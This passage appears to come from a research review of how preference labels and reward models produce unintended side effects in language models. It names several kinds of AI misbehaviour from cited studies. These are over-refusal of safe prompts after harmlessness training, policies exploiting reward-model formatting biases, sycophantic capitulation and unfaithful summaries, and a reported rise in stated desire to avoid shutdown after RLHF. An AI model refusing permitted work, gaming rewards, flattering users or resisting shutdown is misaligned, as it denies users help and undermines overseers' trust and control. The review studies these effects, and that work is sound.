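Answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, even though 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these answers because they didn't answer the question, rather than out of hostility to the environment. In one example, a beginner asks for help building a website, and most people would pick the answer that explains how to start over the one that recommends choosing a host that runs on renewable energy.

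Even if every such choice is sensible, the data can contain a misleading pattern. If sustainability mostly appears where it is irrelevant, a reward model can predict the labels by penalising the topic itself, and may then penalise it even when a user asks about solar panels. This would be reward misattribution. Adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant could prevent it.

Labellers for the HH dataset disfavoured answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected, perhaps because many of those answers were unhelpful. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise any admission of doubt rather than unhelpfulness.

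### Labels with no information about safety

Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, but the pairs of answers they compared varied in different ways, so the labels reflect preferences about different properties. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and vary mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the topic at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, so the pairs vary more in content. Developers can run the first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method to see which properties vary before paying for labels.

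To find out how often labels are uninformative about a property, researchers need a separate rating of that property for each answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) uses such ratings from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare medical answers without knowing which language model wrote them and rate each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. Of the 26,804 comparisons in the full data, made by more than 736 clinicians, 5,168 had the ratings needed for this analysis.

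| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues report that, on harmlessness, 4.0% of votes contradicted the same clinician's safety rating and 42.0% were ties, so 46.0% carried no positive safety signal. In about a fifth of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

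When a clinician rated one answer as safer, the vote went to that answer 93% of the time (54 of 58). At the level of single votes, the data therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's subtitle, which calls preference "a poor proxy for clinical safety". A reward model trained on these votes would receive a mostly correct signal about safety, but only from the little over half of pairs in which the safety ratings differed. Equal ratings don't guarantee safety, since a clinician may give two dangerous answers the same low rating.

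The 4.0% may also be too low, because the same person voted and rated, and someone who has just picked an answer may rate it generously on everything. Independent raters could find more contradictions.

Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well different features predict the votes, using a measure of fit that runs from 0 towards 1. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness, which the paper calls surface features, reached 0.588. A model with every feature reached 0.731, far below the sum of the two scores, so the groups overlap heavily. Completeness is also arguably more than a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous. The small difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that presentation outweighs safety. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere barely helped predict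 the votes, but few answers did either.

Clinicians rated 18.0% of answers from GPT-OSS-120B, the most preferred model overall, as harmful or misleading, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models did not all answer the same cases, so GPT-OSS-120B may have faced harder ones.

### "Harmless" answers in the HH dataset

In the clinical study, voters usually preferred the answer they considered safer. A preferred answer may still be unsafe, and HH shows how much preference and actual safety can differ. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness part of the dataset, a tenth of the total, and classified the reply that workers had preferred in each.

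Only 11.8% of these replies were acceptable, meaning that the model declined a harmful request or explained what was wrong with it. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed in some other way, such as by producing nonsense or not understanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had picked them because the alternative was worse. The researchers classified the replies themselves and read each conversation once, so the exact shares depend on their judgement.

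DPO and reward models train on the contrast between the replies in each pair, so this training does not teach a model to imitate the harmful replies, whereas SFT on them would. But when a confused reply is preferred to a harmful one, training on the contrast also rewards confusion.

The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appear more often in the dataset's harmlessness prompts, while "young", "old" and "American" appear more often in its helpfulness prompts. A model could learn to associate refusing with certain groups, although nobody labelled answers for that purpose.

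Chehbouni and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B with SFT and then DPO. They chose old models because extensive safety training in newer ones could confuse the results. They trained each model on the helpfulness data alone, on all of HH, or on HH without the prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms. They then counted refusals on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with similar-sounding safe ones.

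| Model | Prompts | Helpful data only | Full HH | Filtered HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness labels made models refuse more unsafe prompts, as intended, but also far more safe ones. Some of the apparent refusals were models apologising for not understanding, which the researchers counted because they detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on full HH and in 0.1% after training on the helpful data alone. This fits the finding that many preferred "harmless" replies were failures to understand.

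The side effect also differed between groups. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. After training on full HH, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African American people and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older".

Filtering lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every identity term, as the researchers had predicted, but it also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts. Identity terms for some groups are concentrated in the harmlessness data, so filtering may have weakened safety training in general as well as breaking the association between particular groups and refusal. Removing as many random pairs from each part of the dataset as filtering did would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not test this.

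### Length and formatting in reward models

Length was the first bias in reward models to attract wide attention. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF made over the starting model. Preference labels also favour longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that preferred answers in a set of Arena votes averaged 192 words, while the others averaged 160. In UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, the averages were 198 and 175.

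Longer answers may win because they contain more, so a difference in average length does not show that anyone rewards length itself. Comparing answers edited to differ in only one feature gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues collected answers with a particular kind of formatting and made a second version of each by removing only the formatting. They made 200 pairs for each kind of formatting and recorded how often a judge preferred the formatted version. An unbiased judge would prefer it about half the time.

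| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX, a standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr, a DPO model used as a reward model | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% |

The other three judges preferred bold text far more often than Zephyr did, but they agreed on little else. GPT-4's preference for links matters for datasets it labels, because a link can make an answer look well sourced even if the page doesn't exist. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applied the same approach to features such as jargon and vagueness.

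A high win rate shows that a judge is consistent, but not how strong its preference is. FsfairX might score the bold version higher by 0.01 points each time, or by 2 points. At β = 0.1, the smaller gap would multiply the odds of bold text by about 1.1 and the larger by almost 500 million. The effect of a bias therefore can't be predicted from audits that report only win rates, even when they detect the bias.

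Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create a bias. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They then added edited pairs in which the version with a list was the preferred one. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. These pairs have an unusually large effect because formatting is the only difference within them and no other pairs in the data favour the unformatted answer.

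The researchers then used the reward models to label answers for DPO training of Llama-3-8B-it. Training with any of the reward models made bold text and lists more common, even when the reward model's own training data contained neither. In a second experiment with a less biased starting model, PPO and iterative DPO produced stronger formatting biases than a single round of DPO. Both methods repeatedly generate and score new answers, which gives the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's biases.

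### The effect of one dataset on a reward model's scores

Auditing a finished reward model leaves open whether a bias came from a particular dataset. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, addressed this by comparing two small public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. One had trained on three other datasets, and the other had trained on those plus HH. GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each text in HH's 160,800 pairs had each of 19 features. The researchers then fitted

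r = αᵢ + Σ bₖ × fₖ + error

where fₖ is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 if it does not, and αᵢ is a separate constant for each pair that absorbs the effect of the shared prompt. Each coefficient bₖ is the number of extra points that go with a feature when the others stay the same.

Training on HH raised the reward model's coefficient for harmlessness, which the HH labels were meant to improve, from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. It also had the side effect, probably a welcome one, of weakening the model's existing preference for eloquence, whose coefficient fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

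The reward model gave the human-preferred answer the higher score in 57% of pairs before training and 74% after. Its ranking went from wrong to right in 26% of pairs and from right to wrong in 8%.

Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous or doubtful labels, rather than mistakes by the reward model, explain some of those disagreements. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness within 73% of the pairs. Where it did find one, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. GPT-4 and the reward models could also make the same mistakes, and the researchers note that answers for some features are unstable across different AI labellers.

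The reward model was also sensitive to tone. Rewriting a small sample of the answers in a different style, while trying to preserve their meaning, lowered its agreement with the human labels from 74% to 71%. Making an answer sound more or less positive was the only change with a clear effect.

### Dialect and politics

Reward models can treat groups of users differently even when the labels have nothing to do with those groups. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for the African American Language texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores.

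Lower accuracy makes training noisier for people who write in the dialect, but it doesn't push the policy in any particular direction. Training on lower scores pushes the policy away from the dialect, because avoiding it increases reward.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that training reward models on labels for truthfulness alone can also give them a political lean. Reward models trained on popular datasets of true and false statements tended to score left-leaning political statements higher. Public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had a similar lean, which was stronger in larger models.

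The reward models might lean left because the truthfulness datasets contain politically slanted examples, or because true statements in those datasets share a style with left-leaning statements. The pretrained models might also have leaned left from the start. This last explanation is worth testing because reward models trained on very different labels lean the same way.

### Values from the pretrained model

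Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied what a reward model inherits from the language model it is built on. They used the reward model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had applied this method to two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

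To see whether this pattern was general, the researchers tested ten leading reward models on 54 variations of the question. They used words that psychologists had sorted into agency, which covers individual goals such as freedom and success, and communion, which covers relationships such as love and family. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

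The same split appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave these words, both before and after instruction training. The researchers also used the relationship behind DPO to treat the difference between the two models as a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This reward scored "Freedom" above "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

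A controlled experiment strengthens the evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in values between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed early on, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap.

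Training on more preference data does not always remove the differences between reward models built on different language models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those built on the other two language models after 100,000 preference pairs. Two public reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

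A developer who inspected only the labels would miss side effects that a reward model inherits from the model it started as. This inheritance may also explain an odd result from Zhang and colleagues. Their reward model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time after training on data that contained none, and it started as a Llama model that often used bold text. With only 200 test pairs, though, 57.5% is barely distinguishable from chance.

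The formula for the ideal policy suggests that inherited values could matter more than they seem to. The KL penalty already ties the policy to the values of its starting model. If the reward model comes from the same family, its scores will tend to favour those values too, so training will strengthen them. Christian and colleagues did not train policies to check this, and most of their evidence comes from one-word answers.

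### From correlations to behaviour

A model does not always reproduce the correlations in its preference data. An audit of the dataset would have wrongly predicted how Zephyr, the DPO model in the formatting comparison, treated lists, exclamation marks and bold text. Zephyr was trained on a version of UltraFeedback in which lists appeared in 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of the others, yet it had no preference for lists. Exclamation marks were slightly less common in the preferred answers (22.5% against 24.0%), but Zephyr favoured them 72% of the time. Bold text was a little more common in the preferred answers, but Zephyr disfavoured it.

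A feature can predict labels without having caused them. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of their features influenced people's choices, but point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it did. Whether the model learns it depends on what else in the data predicts the same labels and how easily the model can represent each alternative.

The effect of training also depends on the policy's own answers, whereas preference datasets usually contain answers from other models. A policy that never writes sexual role-play cannot produce more of it just because Arena voters like it. A policy may also learn to produce high-scoring answers of a kind that no labeller saw.

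Average scores can also hide what happens on particular prompts. Revel and colleagues found that the reward model penalised privacy violations more heavily after training on HH, yet Li and colleagues' models leaked more private details after preference training. Both can be true because a reward model can penalise privacy violations on average and still reward compliance with a direct request for private details.

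Even a perfect audit of preference labels could lead to a wrong prediction about which way DPO will shift a model's behaviour. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the labels favoured refusals over compliance, yet DPO made the models refuse less often.

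## Before-and-after tests of training on general-purpose preference data

In a before-and-after test, researchers test a model, train it on general-purpose preference data, and run the same tests again. This measures changes in behaviour that audits of labels and reward models can only predict. Li and colleagues did the broadest study of this kind, covering toxicity, stereotypical bias, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. Their headline figures suggest that preference labels make models less trustworthy in most of these respects, but their results for each stage of training support a narrower conclusion.

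### Five tests on four models

The researchers started from four base models: Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-7B. The Pythia models share a design and a training procedure, and the researchers included Llama to check that the results held in another family. They trained each base model with SFT on the chosen answers from about 100,000 HH pairs, then trained the SFT model separately with PPO and with DPO. This gave them sixteen models to test, counting the base, SFT, PPO and DPO versions of each.

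| Property | Test | Change from base model to PPO or DPO | Stage with most of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical bias | Share of 1,152 biased statements the model agrees with | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA | Down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Share of 1,800 requests that make the model reveal a private detail | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |
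| Ethics | Share of 983 immoral acts the model fails to call wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then a further gain |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of about 1,200 provocative sentence openings | No clear change | Slight rise at SFT, then a fall |

The biased statements cover 24 demographic groups and 16 topics, in three wordings each. Li and colleagues ask the model whether it agrees with each statement and end every prompt with "Between Yes and No, I choose" (shown in their appendix). The score is the share of "Yes" answers. In the ethics test, they describe an act, such as peeking at another student's exam, ask whether it is morally wrong, and end with the same words.

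TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The model saw four or five answers and had to repeat the correct one, so its score also depends on how well it follows that instruction. One sample output gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one. The base models repeated one of the options 92% to 100% of the time, but the researchers don't report this figure for the trained models. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from trained models replying conversationally instead of repeating an option.

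The privacy test covers 18 kinds of personal information. To measure toxicity, the researchers used an automatic detector to score each continuation from 0 to 1, then took the highest score for each opening and averaged these across openings. They also tried harmless openings and system prompts that encouraged toxic language, and again saw no clear change.

### Most of the change came from imitation

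SFT accounts for most of the rise in stereotype agreement and most of the fall in truthfulness. SFT never uses the rejected answers, so comparisons between answers did not cause those shifts, but the labels did decide which answer in each pair the model imitated. Researchers could test whether that mattered by running SFT on the rejected answers instead. If stereotype agreement rose just as much, the cause would be something that chosen and rejected HH answers share, such as their conversational style.

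Privacy leakage, by contrast, rose mainly during PPO and DPO, which use the comparisons, so this increase is the study's best candidate for a harmful side effect of the labels themselves.

The headline averages compare the final models with the base models, so they don't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training. A developer who read only that bias rose by 150% might spend money on better preference labels, when changing the SFT data would probably reduce bias more.

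The study also provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because the learning rate varied with it. The rate for Pythia-1.4B was 50 times the rate for Pythia-6.9B in SFT and 200 times in PPO.

### Tracing a change back to training pairs

Comparing stages shows when a behaviour changed. Li and colleagues also tried to find out which training pairs were responsible, using influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model:

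I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is a test example. Each gradient ∇L is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on that example fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, training on z usually lowers the loss on z′ too, and the influence is negative. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the researchers used an approximation called DataInf.

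They paired the model's answers from before a training stage with its answers from after it and used these pairs as test examples. They used the imitation loss for SFT and the DPO loss for DPO. PPO does not train the policy on preference pairs, so for that stage they analysed the reward model. They reversed the sign of each influence, divided it by the largest influence in the dataset, and averaged over the training examples to get a contribution score between −1 and 1. A positive score means the average training pair pushes the model in the direction it moved.

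Some of the scores match the stage results. For bias in Llama-7B, the score was 0.115 at SFT, 0.044 at PPO and 0.027 at DPO. For privacy in Pythia-6.9B, it was 0.040, 0.088 and 0.124 at the same stages. The truthfulness scores match less well, since Pythia-6.9B scored 0.021 at SFT and 0.025 at DPO, although SFT caused most of the decline in truthfulness across the four models.

The researchers also looked up the scores of individual pairs they expected to be harmful. In one, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the chosen reply begins "Some stereotypes are well-founded". The scores mostly agreed with intuition. But people had picked these pairs by hand, so this checks whether the method is plausible but doesn't show that it can find harmful pairs on its own.

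Dividing by the largest influence makes the scores hard to compare. Suppose that, after the change of sign, 99 pairs have an influence of 0.5 and one has an influence of 10. The contribution score is then 0.06, even though all the influences have the same sign. Without the outlier, it would be 1.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest value. Li and colleagues describe their losses as convex, but a deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters. DataInf is most accurate for models that training has changed only in a restricted, low-rank way, so the researchers compressed each layer's changes into a rank-4 approximation and analysed that. The direct check would be to remove the highest-scoring pairs, retrain, and see whether the side effect shrinks. Li and colleagues suggest such pruning but did not report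 trying it.

### A lean towards "Yes"

Li and colleagues suggest that stereotype agreement rose because training made the models sycophantic. The models may instead have become more likely to answer "Yes", which is a simpler explanation and would also account for part of the ethics result. This is an inference from their prompts and scoring rules, not one of their findings.

A model that answered "Yes" to everything would get the worst possible score on the bias test, where "Yes" is always an error, and a perfect score on the ethics test, where every act is wrong and "No" is always an error. After training, the models' rate of "Yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80% on the stereotypes and from 43% to about 61% on the ethics questions.

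By a rough calculation, a general lean towards "Yes" could account for the whole improvement on the ethics test but less than half of the rise in stereotype agreement. The calculation assumes that training multiplied the odds of "Yes" by the same factor on both tests. The rise in "Yes" answers to 61% on the ethics test takes a factor of about 2, and doubling the odds would have raised stereotype agreement from 40% to only 57%. Its rise to 80% takes a factor of 6, which would have raised "Yes" answers on the ethics test to 82%.

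The way the researchers generated answers may have enlarged both changes. For bias and ethics, they recorded one nearly deterministic answer per question. If the probability of "Yes" moves from 45% to 55%, the recorded answer will usually switch from "No" to "Yes", so small shifts in probability across many questions add up to a large change in the score.

Balanced questions would show whether the models were simply leaning towards "Yes". An ethics test that included harmless acts would detect a model that calls everything wrong, and a bias test could include statements that reject a stereotype. Li and colleagues repeated both tests with system prompts that told the model to ignore morality, and found the same trends. But those prompts kept the yes-or-no format, so the results don't rule out a lean towards "Yes".

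### Missing controls

HH mixes helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels, so it is not purely general-purpose data. Better recognition of immoral acts may be an intended effect of the harmlessness labels rather than a side effect. Training on each part separately, as Chehbouni and colleagues did when they studied refusals, would help show which labels cause the improvement.

The study also had no shuffled-label control, in which researchers randomly swap "chosen" and "rejected" in half of the pairs and train in the same way. The prompts, answers and amount of training stay the same, but the labels carry no information about quality, so any change that still occurs is drift. If privacy leakage rose as much with shuffled labels, the preference for helpful answers could not be the cause.

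The four models date from 2023 and started without instruction training. The "before" measurements therefore come from models that continue text and don't reliably treat a prompt as a question to answer. Almost any training on conversations might greatly change their answers. Developers usually care more about how preference data changes a model that already follows instructions. Comparing the SFT model with the PPO and DPO models comes closer to measuring that.

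### Earlier results from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's InstructGPT became more truthful after training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA questions about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text provided, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The exception was the smallest final model, with 1.3 billion parameters, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

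InstructGPT is a weaker test of side effects than it looks, because its training partly targeted truthfulness. OpenAI screened its roughly 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions, and expected them to consider truthfulness and possible harm when ranking answers. People also judged the models' free-form answers, whereas Li and colleagues used multiple choice.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. The advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. The simplest explanation is that InstructGPT had become better at following instructions of every kind.

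InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. OpenAI's researchers suspect that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. HH's labellers, however, tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty, so preference data could make a model hedge more or less depending on who the labellers are and what the developer tells them.

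The "alignment tax" appeared as lower scores in reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and translation from French. Increasing the KL penalty sharply reduced the reward and did not fully restore performance on the two reading benchmarks OpenAI used to test this change. Mixing pretraining text into the training worked better, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tasks.

Anthropic's experiments are the closest comparison with those of Li and colleagues, because both used the HH data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF raised large models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, and that the gain grew with model size. Two differences could explain why Li and colleagues found a decline instead. Anthropic skipped SFT on chosen answers, the stage that caused most of the decline in the later study. Its largest model also had 52 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as the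 largest that Li and colleagues trained.

Model size mattered for other abilities. Bai and colleagues' small models lost accuracy on a range of language benchmarks after RLHF, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained. They warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Li and colleagues expected their trends to hold in larger models, since earlier research had not found larger models to be more trustworthy on these properties. Separating the two explanations would require training small and large models both with and without SFT.

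The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also showed up in the trained policies. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. When Anthropic trained for both, some early policies overcorrected and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any distress. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. Workers picked the more harmful reply, so the model could easily learn to refuse harmful requests but had difficulty learning a better response, because the labels only identified what to avoid.

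The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected larger reward models less. Giving the harmlessness labels ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model, but by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model.

Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then used language models to write test questions about a much wider range of behaviour (*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, 2022). They found that more RLHF made models express stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. These answers to test questions do not show that a model would do anything to prevent a shutdown.

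### Bias and ethics in newer models

Studies of newer models cover one or a few properties each and use different training data, so they show only whether particular directions hold.

For racial bias, the large increase does not reappear. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on HH data. They did not ask the models whether they agreed with stereotypes. Instead they showed a model the same message in African American English and in Standard American English, and compared the probabilities it gave to words such as personality traits when describing the speaker. The association score for a trait is the average of

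log [ P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English) ]

Before training, Llama 3 linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. This pattern remained after DPO. The average association score, a log ratio, rose by 0.175, so the ratio itself grew by about 19%. When the model first underwent SFT on other data, the ratio grew by only about 5%. The abstract of a workshop version of *Aligning to What?* is more negative, reporting that training mostly worsened the biases or left them about the same.

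Other tests that avoid yes-or-no questions also found little change. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 when researchers compared the probabilities of paired sentences. In a test of gender and occupation, Bai and colleagues found that large models had much the same biases after RLHF as before. These results fit the idea that the doubling of stereotype agreement partly reflects a tendency to answer "Yes", although the models and measures also differ in other ways.

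*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models trained for reasoning with variants of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, against an instruction-trained baseline. With ordinary prompts, stereotyping rose from 4.9% to 14.4% and toxicity from 17.7% to 31.4%. Accuracy on ethics questions fell from 59.1% to 53.3%, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. Refusals of those questions rose from 0.5% to 15.8%, which could more than explain the fall if the test counts refusals as wrong answers. Because the training was aimed at reasoning, these results are at most indirect evidence about preference labels.

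### Political stances in newer models

The finding that SFT causes most of the change has held up well for opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. During training, they repeatedly tested the models with 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

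SFT changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these changes are also side effects, but not of preference labels.

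The researchers then trained on UltraFeedback or HH with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that does not compare the policy with its starting model. They describe the resulting changes as minimal. Their figures for UltraFeedback are smaller than the largest SFT effect, but not negligible:

| Topic | Change in neutral answers, PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
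| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The models became less neutral in all nine cases. This agrees with Perez and colleagues, who saw stronger political views after RLHF. The shift could still be drift, because all three training runs used the original labels.

A second experiment tested whether labels can change stances at all. Bhatia and colleagues generated one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supporting answer as chosen in one version of the data and the opposing answer as chosen in the other. When the labels favoured support, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO hardly changed it under either set of labels, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. In a further test, lowering β allowed larger shifts.

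Li and colleagues' study lacks a control like reversing the labels. The reversal shows that preference labels can change a model's stance under DPO when the chosen and rejected answers clearly differ in stance. The answers in UltraFeedback and HH seldom differ in this way, so their labels carry little information about stance. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence of a similar pattern for safety in Google's Gemini models.

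### A side effect that grows most during DPO

Faithfulness to a source is a counterexample. A faithful summary reports what a document claims, even if the claim is false or offensive, or openly says where it departs from the document. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. The model was likely to agree with one claim and disagree with the other. The researchers define the faithfulness gap as

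share of faithful summaries when the model agrees − share when it disagrees

They measured it at successive training stages of the open Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 models, and also trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on Tulu 3's data.

| Model | Gap after SFT (points) | Gap after DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by the researchers | 9.7 | 21.8 |

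The errors also became harder to notice. On documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries that stated the opposite of the source without any warning rose from 6.2% after SFT to 46.9% after DPO. However, these documents were artificial and written in a confident, official tone. When models were asked directly to summarize real social media posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but most of these softened the claims and almost none reversed them.

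Safety training explains only part of the gap. When Zahraei and colleagues removed the safety data from both stages of their own run, the models became more faithful on the unsafe and prejudiced documents, by 2.2 points after SFT and 7.5 points after DPO. But the overall gap after DPO shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, of which DPO still added 11.5. The gap that remained must come from the other training data or from drift.

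Zahraei and colleagues propose that faithful summaries of objectionable documents are the rejected answers in the DPO pairs. Their check of Tulu 3's reward model gives this only limited support. The reward model scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of the safety pairs, compared with 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics such as politics. It therefore favoured faithful summaries least often where the models were least faithful, but it still favoured them in most pairs. Zahraei and colleagues also caution that the DPO algorithm may not be the cause, since another method trained on the same preferences might produce the same gap. Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the data would require models trained with several algorithms on identical data.

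## Experiments on sycophancy, overconfidence and misleading answers

Reduced truthfulness is the best-studied side effect of preference labels, partly because the failures are easy to provoke. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. OpenAI also withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was sycophantic.

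Sycophancy has three common explanations. Labellers may like agreement, in which case they should favour it even when they know the truth. They may prefer accuracy but fail to notice errors, in which case the problem should shrink when the reward comes from an answer key. Or the model may have agreed too readily before preference training began, in which case tests run before that training should already show the behaviour.

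### Agreement in the labels

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on all the features predicted the labels correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

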